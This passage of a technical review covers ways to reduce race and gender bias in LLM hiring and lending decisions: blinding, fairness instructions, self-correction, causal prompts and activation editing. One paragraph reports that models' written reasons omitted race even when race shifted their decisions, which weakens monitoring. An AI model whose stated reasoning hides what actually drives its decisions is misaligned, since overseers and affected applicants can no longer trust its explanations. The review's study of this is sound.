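*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) examined such details on a larger scale in Singapore. The researchers started from 100 neutral résumés and made 4,000 variants by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with four ethnic groups and two genders. None of the résumés contained a name, but the 18 models tested could identify the intended groups with high accuracy. The models favoured the markers associated with Chinese and Caucasian men, both when comparing two candidates and when scoring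 each one for a shortlist.

By contrast, *Beyond the Name*, by Chen and Xiao, found that models' decisions hardly changed with an applicant's apparent ethnicity. The paper points out that Tan and colleagues, who attributed the ethnic signal mainly to declared languages, had not tested the other cues in isolation. Chen and Xiao therefore kept the language line the same in every résumé and varied only the community activities and interests. Nine open models still identified the applicant's background every time when the cues were explicit, and in 9% to 69% of cases, depending on the model, when the cues were faint. But suitability scores for minority applicants were within 0.13 points of those for Anglo applicants on a 100-point scale.

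The yes-or-no decisions are weak evidence of fairness. Chen and Xiao wrote every résumé to meet all the mandatory criteria, and most of the models shortlisted everyone, so those models could not show a gap between groups. The scores are better evidence because they could have differed and didn't. A difference of 0.13 points could still matter if an employer interviews only the top scorer among nearly tied candidates, but the study was too small to measure a difference that small reliably.

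Chen and Xiao also found that the format of a test can create a gap. When the models had to choose between two versions of a résumé, minority applicants appeared to be selected at only 0.39 times the Anglo rate. When the models could also declare a tie, seven of the nine did so for at least 94% of the pairs, and the disparity disappeared. Gaps from head-to-head comparisons therefore call for caution, but the test format doesn't account for the shortlist results in Singapore. Although the two studies used different countries, models and cues, together they suggest that proxies can change decisions but often don't.

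### Having a second model rewrite the file

Deleting fields leaves the applicant's prose unchanged. A model can instead rewrite the whole file, including the prose, but it may leave group signals in the text or add new ones. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization* (2026) found that gender could still be recovered from German résumés written by language models, even after the text had been anonymised and its wording made gender-neutral.

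*Automating inequality?*, a Bocconi University study published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in November 2026, shows how a gender signal can enter a résumé. Elass (2024), *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, preregistered the design, in which models are told that the job seeker is a woman, that he is a man, or nothing about gender, and then write and screen résumés. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the main experiment used six models to generate 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations. After the researchers removed direct references to gender, a classifier still identified the assigned gender with 81% accuracy. The models must have introduced this difference, since no real man or woman wrote any of the text.

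Software should remove explicit details, such as the name, before a model rewrites the text. If a model reads the name and then writes a "neutral" summary, the name can affect which achievements it includes and how it describes them, and deleting the name afterwards does not undo this. The rewriting model also needs plenty of facts to work from. In the Bocconi study, more specific information about education and experience reduced some of the differences in the generated text, but did not remove every difference in how models then assessed the applicants.

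Those assessments showed almost no gender gap on average, but women were at a disadvantage in some male-dominated occupations and men in some female-dominated ones. In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), a collection of expert reactions, Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School reports that scores differed by about 2.7% in the most segregated occupations. He adds that where women hold fewer than 10% of the jobs, a female applicant was 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass the first filter. He concludes that auditors should check each occupation separately.

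Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) found a similar pattern in more than 14,000 synthetic Mexican résumés. Women applying for jobs such as truck driver scored higher when presented to a model as men, and men applying for jobs in nursing or primary teaching scored higher when presented as women. In Rozado's side-by-side tests, by contrast, models favoured women in all 70 professions, so the pattern may depend on the model or on the format of the question.

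Gaps that favor men in some occupations and women in others are a good argument for blinding. A fixed bonus for women would help them in truck driving but widen the existing gap in nursing. Deleting the stated gender removes its direct effect in both occupations. The 81% figure shows why some of the gap could survive, but not how much.

### When a proxy is also a qualification

Some proxies for group membership are also job qualifications, so deleting them removes relevant information. In a hypothetical example, a clinic with many Vietnamese-speaking patients has four nursing posts and 40 equally good applicants. Eight speak Vietnamese, and seven of those eight are of Vietnamese descent. A model that sees which languages applicants speak can fill all four posts with nurses who can talk to these patients in Vietnamese. If that information is deleted, the 40 applications look equal, and the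 model will pick an average of 0.8 Vietnamese speakers.

The clinic could have the rewriting step replace the line with "speaks a language the post requires". All eight speakers would then have the same line, so the one who is not of Vietnamese descent would get the same treatment as the other seven. Applicants of Vietnamese descent would still be accepted more often than others, because more of them speak the language. This would meet the same-decision target but not the equal-acceptance one, and the clinic would still have to decide which target it should aim for.

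The replacement is harder when the relevant experience is spread across a paragraph. "Three years of running blood-pressure checks at a Vietnamese community centre" could become "three years of running blood-pressure checks at a community centre", which keeps the clinical work but hides the experience with that community. *Beyond the Name* argues that software can remove a name or language field by rule, but that removing cues from prose means cutting whole passages because the cues aren't in separate fields. This weakens the application. When Chen and Xiao's models had to choose between a résumé with its activities and interests section and the same résumé without it, they chose the fuller version in about 59% to 65% of cases.

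Uneven cutting could therefore create a new bias. If the software removes that section only when it mentions an ethnic association, members of those associations end up with less information in their files than other applicants. An employer should cut a section from all files or from none, and should use the job description to decide which details to keep before seeing any applicants. The employer can usually remove a hobby but has to keep a language the job requires, even if it reveals ethnicity.

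### When to start with blinding

Blinding is the right first step when an audit shows that an explicit detail irrelevant to the task changes decisions. In the study by Keita and colleagues, for example, changing the name line alone changed DeepSeek's salary estimates. Blinding also works better on short, structured files. A loan form with income, debts and repayment history has fewer possible proxies than a two-page résumé, although an address can still reveal a lot.

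Software has to delete group information, such as a name, before the text reaches any model. Asking a model to imagine that it cannot see the name does not guarantee that the name won't affect its decision, because the name is still in the input.

The employer should keep the deleted details in a separate record that the model cannot read. Without group labels, nobody can check whether the blinded system accepts different groups at different rates, or whether the redaction software misses more names in one group than another. Auditors should swap the details that survive redaction, such as colleges, associations and career breaks, rather than names, and report the results by occupation. Since many recent models favour women and Black applicants when names are visible, blinding may lower those groups' acceptance rates.

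## Instructing the model to ignore group membership

Blinding can leave proxies in the file, and some files have to keep details that reveal a person's group. The user can also easily add a sentence to the prompt asking the model to disregard race, gender and similar characteristics. This can be done with any rented model, even if the user doesn't know which group the model favours.

Unlike deletion, an instruction leaves the name in the prompt, so it can't guarantee that the name won't affect the decision. It may weaken the name's influence, but it may also change decisions in unintended ways, such as making the model stricter with everyone.

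### The basic wordings and the best early result

Tamkin and colleagues compared many of the common wordings on Claude 2.0, using their 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision. In the plainest, they told the model it was really important that demographic characteristics not influence the decision, with "really" appearing once, twice or four times. In another, they warned it that discrimination is illegal. In a third, they told it that a technical quirk had forced the system to show the full profile, and asked it to imagine that the protected characteristics had been removed and decide on that basis. In a fourth, they ruled out affirmative action. In other versions, the model had to think aloud about how to avoid bias before it answered.

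The legal warning and the imagined redaction worked best, each lowering the average discrimination score across seven attributes to about 0.15. At that score, a 50% chance of a yes becomes about 54%, though the remaining bias on any one attribute can be larger than the average.

A model could also reach a low score by giving every applicant the same answer. To check for this, Tamkin and colleagues compared the model's decisions with and without the instruction and found a correlation of about 0.92 for both wordings. The model mostly still rated the same applicants highly. But a correlation doesn't change when every score falls by the same amount, so a model that had become much stricter with everyone could pass this check.

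The scenarios were single paragraphs about hypothetical people and had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether the decisions got better or worse. The discrimination score also varied about as much between writing styles, with no fairness instruction, as it did between the instructions. Still, the experiment was good evidence that a sentence or two of instruction could remove most of a measured bias. Karvonen and Marks cite a second early study, by Veldanda and colleagues, in which instructions also worked on real résumés with altered names.

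### Collapse

Nguyen and Tan tested similar sentences on two much smaller models, Google's Gemma 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. Each hiring profile listed a job, a name, years of experience, a degree and a number of referrals, and the fairness sentence came at the end. The table shows the BiasScore for hiring and the change in the overall acceptance rate, in percentage points.

| Sentence added | Gemma BiasScore | Gemma acceptance | Llama BiasScore | Llama acceptance |
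|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.55 | – | 26.79 | – |
| Do not discriminate | 20.34 | −20 | 1.79 | +30 |
| Do not discriminate, it is illegal and unethical | 20.63 | −36 | 1.30 | +30 |
| We do not support affirmative action | 0 | −64 | 0.65 | +30 |
| It is very important that demographics have no influence | 0 | −64 | 0.60 | +30 |

The plain request made Gemma much more biased. Its BiasScore rose from 8.55 to 20.34, which means that the share of profiles for which the name made a difference rose from 17%–20% to 41%–47%. Some of that increase may have come from the fall in Gemma's acceptance rate from 64% to 44%, which could have put more applicants close to the cut-off. The published figures do not separate this from a stronger effect of the name itself.

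Both models collapsed under the more emphatic wording. Gemma's score reached exactly zero only because it rejected every applicant, while Llama accepted nearly everyone.

An invented example shows why a collapsed model is not fair. Suppose that under name B the applicants' margins for a yes are spread evenly from −2 to 2, and that name A adds 0.2 to every margin. The model accepts 50% of applicants under name B and 55% under name A, a gap of 5 points. An instruction then lowers every margin by 3. The highest margin is now −0.8, so the model rejects everyone and the gap is zero, but name A still adds 0.2 to every margin. If the employer later rewrites the prompt to interview more applicants and the margins rise back by 3, the 5-point gap returns.

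Anyone testing an instruction should therefore compare acceptance rates with and without it. An auditor who can see the scores can do better by taking the same number of top-scoring applicants in both conditions and comparing the gaps among them. In the example, the top half of all the files would show the same gap with and without the instruction.

### When the prompt looks like a real one

Karvonen and Marks tested instructions on larger models and in more realistic prompts. They wrote four:

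- a two-sentence reminder that discrimination is illegal
- a warning adapted from Tamkin and colleagues, which rules out discrimination both for and against disadvantaged groups
- a request to check for hidden assumptions, and to ask whether a requirement the candidate lacks is truly necessary
- a long statement of principles, which warns that favouring any race replaces one bias with another

The models screened at least 111 real IT résumés with names and pronouns that signalled race and gender. In the short version of the test, the average racial gap over the four instructions was below 2 points for all seven models. Karvonen and Marks then added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page, as a real employer might. In some tests they also told the model that over 200 people had applied for 10 interviews and that it should accept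 only roughly the top 10%.

The table gives the average racial gap for the commercial models, in percentage points in favour of Black candidates. The Claude column shows Claude 4 Sonnet in the first two rows and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the last two.

| Test | Claude | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt, answer only | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Meta's details, answer only | 8.9 | 8.4 | 6.6 |
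| Meta's details, reasons first | 2.4 | 0.1 | 3.8 |
| Meta's details, reasons first, top 10% only | 7.8 | 7.3 | 4.6 |

Among the four open models, the average gap with Meta's details ranged from 2 points to nearly 12, and Mistral Small's gap reached almost 15 with two of the instructions. The models also tended to favour women, usually by a smaller margin.

Some individual results in the short test showed more bias than the averages. GPT-4o accepted women 6.8 points more often than men when given the hidden-assumptions instruction, and Mistral Small favoured Black candidates by 5.1 points when given the long statement of principles.

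No instruction was reliably the best. In the answer-only test with Meta's details, each of the four instructions produced the smallest racial gap for at least one of the seven models. The short legal reminder left a gap of 1.3 points for GPT-4o but 11.3 points for Claude 4 Sonnet. Each figure comes from only about 220 to 240 pairs, so some of these differences are probably noise. Even so, an employer would have had little reason to trust the best instruction for one model on another.

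Telling the models not to favour disadvantaged groups didn't stop them from doing so. With the warning that explicitly forbade this, the acceptance rate for Black candidates was 10.8 points higher with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.1 points higher with Claude 4 Sonnet. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the passages on diversity in Meta's culture page might be responsible, but the gaps stayed about the same size when they deleted those passages. Gaps in favour of Black and female candidates also appeared when the company described was Palantir and the job was in Texas.

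A simpler explanation for part of the change is that the short test may have hidden a bias the instructions had never removed, because fewer of its decisions were close to the cut-off. Realistic details made many models more selective. Mistral accepted 81% to 91% of candidates in the short test, depending on the group and the instruction, but only 30% to 53% with Meta's details.

This can't be the whole explanation. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted about 82% of candidates both in the short test with the adapted warning and when given Meta's details and the hidden-assumptions instruction, but the racial gap was 1.4 points in the first case and 7.5 in the second. The comparison is rough because the instructions differ, but the similar acceptance rates left about the same room for a gap.

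A moderate gap in percentage points can also be a large relative difference when the model accepts very few people. In the most selective test, with the hidden-assumptions instruction, GPT-4o accepted 6.3% of candidates with White names and 12.6% of those with Black names. The gap is 6.3 points, but candidates with Black names were twice as likely to get an interview.

Karvonen and Marks reported no results for the unedited models on the same prompt without any of the four instructions. They therefore showed that substantial bias can remain despite an instruction, but not how much bias the instruction removed, or whether it made the bias worse, as an instruction did for Gemma 2B. The prompts also lacked the detailed job descriptions that a real employer would normally supply.

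### Asking for reasons first

A user can also require the model to explain its reasoning before it decides, in the hope that it will weigh the qualifications more carefully. In the tests with Meta's details, the racial gap was much smaller when the models were asked for one or two sentences of reasoning, but adding the top-10% requirement brought most of the gap back. Reasoning therefore did not reliably protect against bias. The smaller gap may again have been related to acceptance rates, which were mostly above 75% when the models reasoned without the top-10% requirement.

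The written reasons did not reveal the problem either. Karvonen and Marks searched them for keywords and had GPT-4o review them in the conditions with a significant gap. They found no mention of race or gender as a factor, and there was none in Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning on the 63 flipped résumés. An instruction to ignore race may make this kind of monitoring harder, because it can lead the model to leave race out of its written reasons whether or not race affects the answer.

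Tan and colleagues tested whether asking for a rationale reduces bias in the 18 models in their Singapore study. Bias tended to rise on average, but it fell in some models, and none of the four tests for a consistent direction was significant. They conclude that asking for a rationale is not a reliable way to debias a model. Since the résumés contained no names, the result also suggests that written reasoning does not reliably stop models from using proxies.

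Some of Tamkin and colleagues' instructions required the model to reason about bias, which is different from reasoning about the applicant. Reasoning about bias has a clearer purpose, but the model can still write a good paragraph on fairness and then make the same decision. Keita and colleagues cite two earlier studies with different results. In one, fairness instructions reduced bias against disabled people, and in the other they hid bias only at the surface.

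### Asking the model to correct itself

Gallegos, Aponte and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Debiasing Large Language Models*, tried two versions of self-correction on GPT-3.5 Turbo. In one, the model explained which of the possible answers relied on invalid assumptions, then chose an answer. In the other, it answered, was asked to remove bias from its answer, and answered again.

The test used 15,556 questions from the BBQ benchmark and a bias score that runs from −1 (every answer contradicts the stereotype) to 1 (every answer follows it). The score fell from 0.136 to 0.045 when the model explained before answering, and to 0.023 when it was asked to answer a second time. The second request changed 19.5% of the answers from wrong to right and 4.5% from right to wrong.

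These improvements are large, but the choice of questions makes them hard to apply to hiring or lending. The correct answer was always some version of "unknown", so a follow-up request that only makes the model more cautious will improve its score. When screening applicants, a more cautious model may reject more of them. On the questions about gender identity, asking the model to answer again also raised the share of unusable replies from 0.3% to 5.1%, and the analysis excluded those replies.

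Anantaprayoon, Kaneko and Okazaki (2025), in *Intent-Aware Self-Correction for Mitigating Social Biases in Large Language Models*, built a more elaborate procedure. One model writes out its reasoning and answer. The same model or another one then marks the response for logic, completeness and objectivity, and the first model revises it up to three times. They tested this on 2,118 BBQ questions, again only those with "unknown" as the right answer.

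GPT-4o-mini got 83.3% right with no help and 77.9% when it wrote out its reasoning. With a one-sentence request to avoid stereotypes and no written reasoning, it got 91.1% right. The full procedure, with that request and the same model as reviewer, reached 92.2%, so the request alone provided most of the improvement.

The choice of reviewer mattered more. GPT-4o-mini reached only 87.4% with the more biased GPT-3.5 as reviewer, which is worse than with the single sentence alone, but 95.3% with Llama 3 70B. Reviewing the answer in a fresh conversation also helped. In one example, GPT-4o-mini had assumed that the Hindu visitor to a farm, rather than the Mormon one, was looking for an animal to sacrifice. It gave this answer full marks when it reviewed it in the same conversation, but a second copy of the model in a fresh conversation gave it zero out of three.

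The gains from self-correction also depend on the task. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, tested it on WinoBias, a set of sentences that mention two people by occupation and then use "he" or "she". The model has to say which person the pronoun refers to. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often a model picked it for one pronoun than for the other, then averaged the sizes of these differences. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 27.8% without debiasing. With the two prompts from Gallegos and colleagues, it scored slightly worse, at 29.0% and 29.6%.

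Sivakumar and colleagues tested several other prompt strategies on four models, and also on BBQ. Some worked well in some cases, but none consistently stopped a model's original biases from carrying over into its prompted answers. Their main measure of carry-over is the correlation, across occupations, between the biases before and after prompting. A high correlation shows that the same occupations still lean the same way. Only the size of the differences shows whether the bias has shrunk, because the correlation would be 1 even if an instruction halved every occupation's bias.

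One of their strategies overcorrected by telling the model the opposite of the stereotype, for example that all flutists are men and all drummers are women. Llama 3 8B's average bias fell to 18.1%, but the correlation with its original biases became negative, at −0.62. It now correctly resolved 95% of the sentences that contradict stereotypes but only 80% of those that match them. The milder claim that "most" flutists are men reduced the average bias further, to 9.3%, but the correlation was still negative. Irrelevant statements, such as that all people are alive, had almost no effect, so the reversal came from the content of the claims.

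### Prompts built on a causal diagram

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Fairness*, try to explain why a simple prohibition fails, using a diagram of how group information can reach a decision. Training text pairs some groups with some occupations and situations too often, such as men with chief executives, and the model learns these associations. When the model later makes a decision about a person, the person's group can influence it in two ways. The first is through text that states the group, such as a pronoun. The second is through apparently neutral facts, such as an occupation, because the model may already associate drivers or secretaries with a gender. The instruction "Do not use gender" addresses only the first.

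They therefore combine three kinds of prompt. The first gets the model to settle the facts before it considers the group. In a WinoBias sentence where a driver gave a teacher a lift and "she" had an accident on the way, the user first asks which of them is more likely to have had the accident, then adds the model's answer to the original question. The second counters the learned association by telling the model to assume that men and women are equally common in both occupations. The third is the usual instruction to ignore group membership.

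Li and colleagues prove that the decision will be independent of the group if the three prompts together block both routes. The proof is sound but gives little practical assurance, because a prompt cannot force a model to treat two things as independent. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions may be hard to meet fully.

On the harder WinoBias sentences, GPT-4 was 15.5 points more accurate when the pronoun matched the stereotype. Combining the first two kinds of prompt cut this difference to 2.2 points, mostly by raising accuracy on sentences that contradicted the stereotype from 82.5% to 94.6%. For Claude 2, the difference fell from 24.6 points to 1.1, but mostly because accuracy on the stereotype-matching sentences dropped from 92.1% to 75.2%. The two results look equally good if only the difference is reported. A lender could similarly shrink the gap in accuracy between two groups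 by making more mistakes about the group it used to judge more accurately.

The prohibition alone did worst, giving Claude 2 a difference of 27.8 points, larger than with no debiasing. Adding the equal-numbers assumption reduced the difference to 4.2 points, and adding the factual question as well reduced it to 1.0.

Sivakumar and colleagues also tested the causal approach and confirmed that it can work much better than self-correction. It lowered Llama 3 8B's average bias from about 28% to about 6%. The correlation with the original biases fell from 0.98 to 0.69 in that model but stayed at 0.88 or higher in Llama 3 70B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 40B.

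Li and colleagues' test on Tamkin and colleagues' yes-or-no scenarios is more relevant to loan decisions than a test on pronouns. They applied the four best of the original instructions to four models, the most capable of which was GPT-4. No instruction was best for every model and characteristic. Adding the factual step further reduced the remaining differences in all four models, but no combination eliminated them.

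For these scenarios, the factual step was to delete all demographic information, ask the model for a decision, and then show it that decision along with the full profile. The first half is blinding. An employer who already has a decision on the redacted file can normally use it, since asking again with the full profile only lets the group information affect the answer. Asking again makes sense when the group is relevant to the task, as a patient's sex can be in medicine.

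### Small models, old models and newer ones

These failures may be specific to small or older models, and size is a good explanation for the results on collapse. Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B have only two to three billion parameters, and a model that rejects every applicant when reminded to be fair has probably not followed the instruction in any useful sense. The larger models that Karvonen and Marks tested with the four instructions alone did nothing as extreme.

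Model size doesn't explain why the gaps persisted in realistic prompts. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all widely used commercial models in 2025, could follow far more complicated instructions than a request to disregard race. Yet their gaps were as large as those of much smaller open models, and larger than those of Gemma-2 27B.

The objection about the models' age is stronger, because all of them are now well over a year old. Newer models may follow fairness instructions more closely, or have less bias to begin with. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant racial gap. But that audit used one-word decisions on short profiles, and the earlier models also looked fair on short tests. The 2026 study by Tan and colleagues is also more recent, but it tested requests for a rationale, not instructions to ignore race or gender.

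The evidence that more capable models respond better to debiasing prompts is mixed. Sivakumar and colleagues suggest that reasoning ability may help. Of the four models they tested, Llama 3 70B scored highest on a general test of knowledge and reasoning, and statements that contradicted stereotypes changed its pattern of bias more than any other model's. But the causal prompt changed that pattern much less in Llama 3 70B than in the smaller Llama model. Four models are too few to establish a trend, and none of these tests involved decisions about applicants.

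The older results justify testing an instruction on a current model, but not assuming that it will fail. The test should use the employer's full prompt, including the company description and any limit on the number of interviews, and run the same pairs with and without the instruction. If the instruction helps, keeping it takes almost no effort. If a gap remains and the cause is a name, deleting the name is safer than a stronger warning. With an open model, the employer can also edit the activations, which reduced bias more reliably than instructions did in experiments by Nguyen and Tan and by Karvonen and Marks.

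## Editing the model's internal representations

Even when a model is instructed to ignore race, its activations still reflect the applicant's name. With an open model, an engineer can leave the file and prompt unchanged and edit the activations as the model runs, setting the part that tracks group membership to the same value for every applicant. This can also weaken the effect of proxies that nobody thought to delete, because the edit acts on what the model has inferred about the applicant.

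### Finding a direction for race or gender

The usual method starts with matched texts, such as loan applications that are identical except for a Black or a White name. The engineer runs the model on all of them, records the activations at one layer, and averages them for each group to get m_A and m_B. The difference, d = m_A − m_B, is a vector, usually with several thousand entries, that shows how the activations shift on average when only the group changes.

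Dividing d by its length gives a unit vector u. For any activation vector v, the dot product v·u is the component of v along u, which measures how far v lies towards group A's side.

Bolukbasi and colleagues found their gender direction for word vectors in a similar way. The method assumes that the model represents the attribute along a roughly straight line. Karvonen and Marks cite evidence that language models represent many concepts this way, but the assumption has to hold for the particular attribute and model.

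### Adding, projecting and affine editing

Suppose a model's activations had only two entries. Group A averages 3 on the first entry, group B averages 1, and both average 5 on the second. Then d is (2, 0), u is (1, 0), and the component along u is the first entry. The table shows what three edits do to a typical member of each group.

| Edit | Formula | Group A, (3, 5) | Group B, (1, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
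| Adding a vector | v + αd, here with α = −0.5 | (2, 5) | (0, 5) |
| Projecting the direction out | v − (v·u)u | (0, 5) | (0, 5) |
| Affine editing | v − (v·u − b)u, here with b = 2 | (2, 5) | (2, 5) |

Steering usually adds the same vector to every applicant's activations, so the two groups stay 2 apart. This can still change the acceptance gap, because later layers may respond differently to the shifted activations, but it doesn't remove the group signal. To bring the groups together, the engineer would have to push them in opposite directions, which requires knowing each applicant's group and deliberately treating the groups differently.

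Steering also requires choosing a strength, α. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested steering as a remedy for models' preference for standard English, tuning the strength separately for each of six models. Steering reduced a measure of bias based on token probabilities by 7% to 21%. Even after steering, when the preceding text was in African American English, the models chose the continuation in the same dialect only 50% to 66% of the time. The test involved no decisions about people, but it shows that steering can leave most of a bias in place even when its strength is tuned for each model.

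Projection sets the component to zero for everyone, which removes the difference between the groups. But zero may be an unusual value. In the example, the groups average 3 and 1, so the edit gives the later layers activations unlike those they normally process. In preliminary tests, Karvonen and Marks found that projection worked on Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

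Affine editing avoids this by setting the component to b, the midpoint between the two group averages. Like projection, it has no strength setting to tune, and the engineer doesn't need to know which group the model favours. Both edits also erase differences within each group. Affine editing sets every applicant's first component to 2, so an applicant from group A at (3.4, 5) moves to (2, 5). If the extra 0.4 above the group average reflected something relevant to the job, the model can no longer use it from that direction.

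### What equal averages guarantee

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) showed in *LEACE* that an edit stops a linear classifier from recognising the group exactly when it gives both groups the same average activations. A linear classifier multiplies each entry of the activations by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so its average score for a group equals its score for the group's average activations. If the two groups have the same average activations, any linear classifier therefore gives them the same average score.

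They proved that when the groups' average activations are equal, no linear classifier can predict the group better than a constant guess that ignores the activations. "Better" here means a lower average penalty under any convex loss, a class that includes the losses normally used to train classifiers. Conversely, if the averages differ at all, a linear classifier whose prediction varies slightly in the direction of the difference does better than a constant guess.

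Adding a vector, projection and affine editing all change a representation v into Pv + c, where P is a matrix and c is a fixed vector. If the difference between the group averages is d before the edit, it is Pd afterwards, so the edit removes the difference when Pd is zero. Adding a vector leaves d unchanged, while projection and affine editing remove it if they use the direction of d itself.

Of the many edits that pass the test, LEACE changes the activations least, measured by average squared distance. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, projects out the group difference, and then reverses the rescaling. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that LEACE reduces to plain projection when the activations already average zero and vary equally in every direction.

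An edit that passes the test doesn't guarantee equal decisions, even if it is made at the end of the model, where the margin between yes and no is usually a linear function of the normalised activations. Suppose three applicants from group A have margins of −2, 1 and 1, and three from group B have margins of 2, −1 and −1. Both groups' margins average zero, but the model accepts two applicants from A and one from B. An edit at an earlier layer guarantees even less, because the layers after it are not linear.

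### The scaled direction

Karvonen and Marks used affine editing with one change. They divided each entry of d by that entry's standard deviation before rescaling the vector to length one, because this reduced the damage to the Gemma-3 models' general abilities. But they applied the scaled direction to unscaled activations, so their edit is not guaranteed to pass the test.

Suppose the group averages differ by d = (2, 1), and the standard deviations of the two entries are 2 and 1. Dividing each entry of d by its standard deviation gives (1, 1), and scaling that to length 1 gives u, which is about (0.71, 0.71). The component of d along u is about 2.12, so the edit removes 2.12 × u = (1.5, 1.5) from the difference. The averages still differ by (2, 1) − (1.5, 1.5) = (0.5, −0.5).

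The remaining difference is about a third as long as the original one, and a linear classifier can still use it. A classifier that subtracts the second entry from the first gets exactly the same scores as before the edit, because the edit always changes both entries by the same amount. Projecting along the unscaled d would have removed the whole difference. LEACE would also have removed it, because it scales the activations as well as the direction and reverses the scaling afterwards.

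The edit may still have worked, since it acted at every layer and the model may make little use of what remains. But LEACE's mathematical guarantee doesn't cover this version, so evidence that it works has to come from the model's decisions.

### What linear edits can leave behind

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, point out that LEACE's guarantee covers only the data used to calculate the edit, so the averages may differ again on new files. They also prove that erasure can create a difference between equally qualified people if the groups in the original data differ in qualifications.

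For example, in the earlier invented pool, 60 of 100 applicants in group A are qualified, and 40 of 100 in group B are. Suppose one entry of the activations, q, is 1 for qualified applicants and 0 for the others, and another, g, is 1 for group A and 0 for group B. The averages of (q, g) are then (0.6, 1) in group A and (0.4, 0) in group B. After any edit that makes these averages equal, the only linear score of q and g that can remain is q − 0.2g, which averages 0.4 in both groups, or a multiple of it. But under that score, a qualified applicant from A gets 0.8, while one from B gets 1.

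So an edit that equalises the overall averages can work against the same-decision target. As He and colleagues show, this conflict is unavoidable whenever group and qualification are associated and the edit keeps any linear information about qualification. They confirmed the effect on image models. After LEACE, software comparing patients with the same diagnosis could still detect from chest X-rays whether a patient had a chest tube. An engineer can avoid the problem by calculating the direction from matched files, in which both groups have the same qualifications. Then d becomes (0, 1), and the edit leaves q unchanged.

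Matching the groups' averages doesn't remove nonlinear signals. Suppose one entry of the representation is −1 for half of group A, 1 for the other half, and 0 for everyone in group B. Both groups average zero, so the averages give a linear classifier no way to tell them apart. But squaring the entry identifies the group perfectly, and the later layers of a language model can compute functions like this.

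Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, try to remove these signals too. They train one small network to turn the activations into a code and another to rebuild the activations from the code and the group label. The training penalises errors in the rebuilt activations and any statistical dependence between the code and the group. Since the second network receives the group label separately, the code doesn't have to contain it. They prove that if the rebuilding is perfect and the code is independent of the group, no classifier can recover the group from the code, and the code keeps all the other information in the activations.

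The proof assumes that everything else in the activations is independent of the group. This is often false in real applications, where some qualifications are also proxies for the group. Training also only approximates the ideal. On short biographies processed by BERT, an older language model, a classifier could guess gender from the code with about 56% accuracy, which is close to chance. Another classifier could still identify the person's profession from 28 options with about 74% accuracy, compared with 56% to 61% for two versions of the best earlier method. With Llama 3.2 1B, the figures were 63% for gender and 81% for profession.

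These tests used a separate classifier to make predictions from the code, so they don't show how a language model's own decisions would change if the edit ran inside it. Simai and colleagues also caution that erasure doesn't guarantee fairness and that incomplete erasure can give a false sense of protection.

### Hiring gaps after affine editing

Karvonen and Marks calculated their race and gender directions from the short decision scenarios of Tamkin and colleagues. They applied the edit to every token at every layer while four open models screened real résumés. Each prompt also contained one of the four instructions not to discriminate, so the test measured the effect of adding the edit to an instruction.

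The table shows the racial gap before and after the edit, averaged over the four instructions. Positive gaps favour Black candidates, or candidates from historically Black colleges. The General Motors test used names and told the model to accept only about the top 10% of applicants. The last column gives the change in accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. All figures are in percentage points.

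| Model | Names, Meta | Colleges, Meta | Names, General Motors | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 → −0.5 | 2.3 → 0.3 | 5.3 → 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 → 0.5 | 2.6 → 1.0 | 2.5 → 0.0 | −1.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 → 0.2 | 7.6 → −2.1 | 5.3 → −0.6 | −3.7 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 → −0.6 | 7.6 → −1.0 | 5.7 → 0.2 | −0.1 |

Karvonen and Marks describe the remaining gaps as typically under 1 point and always under 2.5. Every instruction used in the same prompts left much larger gaps. The edit also worked on the college files, where deleting names could not have helped. The directions came from one-paragraph hypothetical cases but still worked on full résumés.

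The 2.5-point limit applies to the averages, and some gaps under single instructions were larger. With the instruction to check for hidden assumptions, Gemma-3 12B accepted women 5.4 points more often than men after the edit, up from 3.6 points before it. With the warning adapted from Tamkin and colleagues, the same model favoured candidates from historically Black colleges by 8.6 points before the edit and candidates from predominantly White colleges by 4.5 points after it. Each figure comes from at most about 220 pairs, so chance may explain part of these gaps. But the college gap in Gemma-3 12B changed direction under all four instructions, which suggests a mild overcorrection.

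The gap alone also doesn't show whether acceptance rates rose or fell. In the Meta test with names, the edit reduced Mistral's acceptance rate from 45.5% to 32.7% for Black candidates and from 33.9% to 33.2% for White candidates, so nearly all of the change came from rejecting more Black candidates. Gemma-3 12B accepted more candidates from both groups after the edit. Its acceptance rates rose from 48.3% for White candidates and 58.6% for Black candidates to about 67% for both.

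Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes in acceptance mainly to the correction of the bias. That can't fully explain the result for Gemma-3 12B, which accepted both groups more often than it had accepted either before the edit. Closing the gap didn't require that. A likely reason is that the midpoint was computed from other texts. If résumés normally lie elsewhere along the direction, setting the component to that midpoint shifts every applicant's activations, which can also shift the margins. An employer with a fixed number of interviews could correct for this by interviewing the same number of top-scoring candidates as before.

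The losses on MMLU were negligible for two models, but Gemma-3 12B lost a considerable 3.7 points. MMLU scores are also weak evidence of whether an edited model can still pick out good candidates. The experiment couldn't measure that directly because the résumé task had no correct answers.

### Race subspaces in small models

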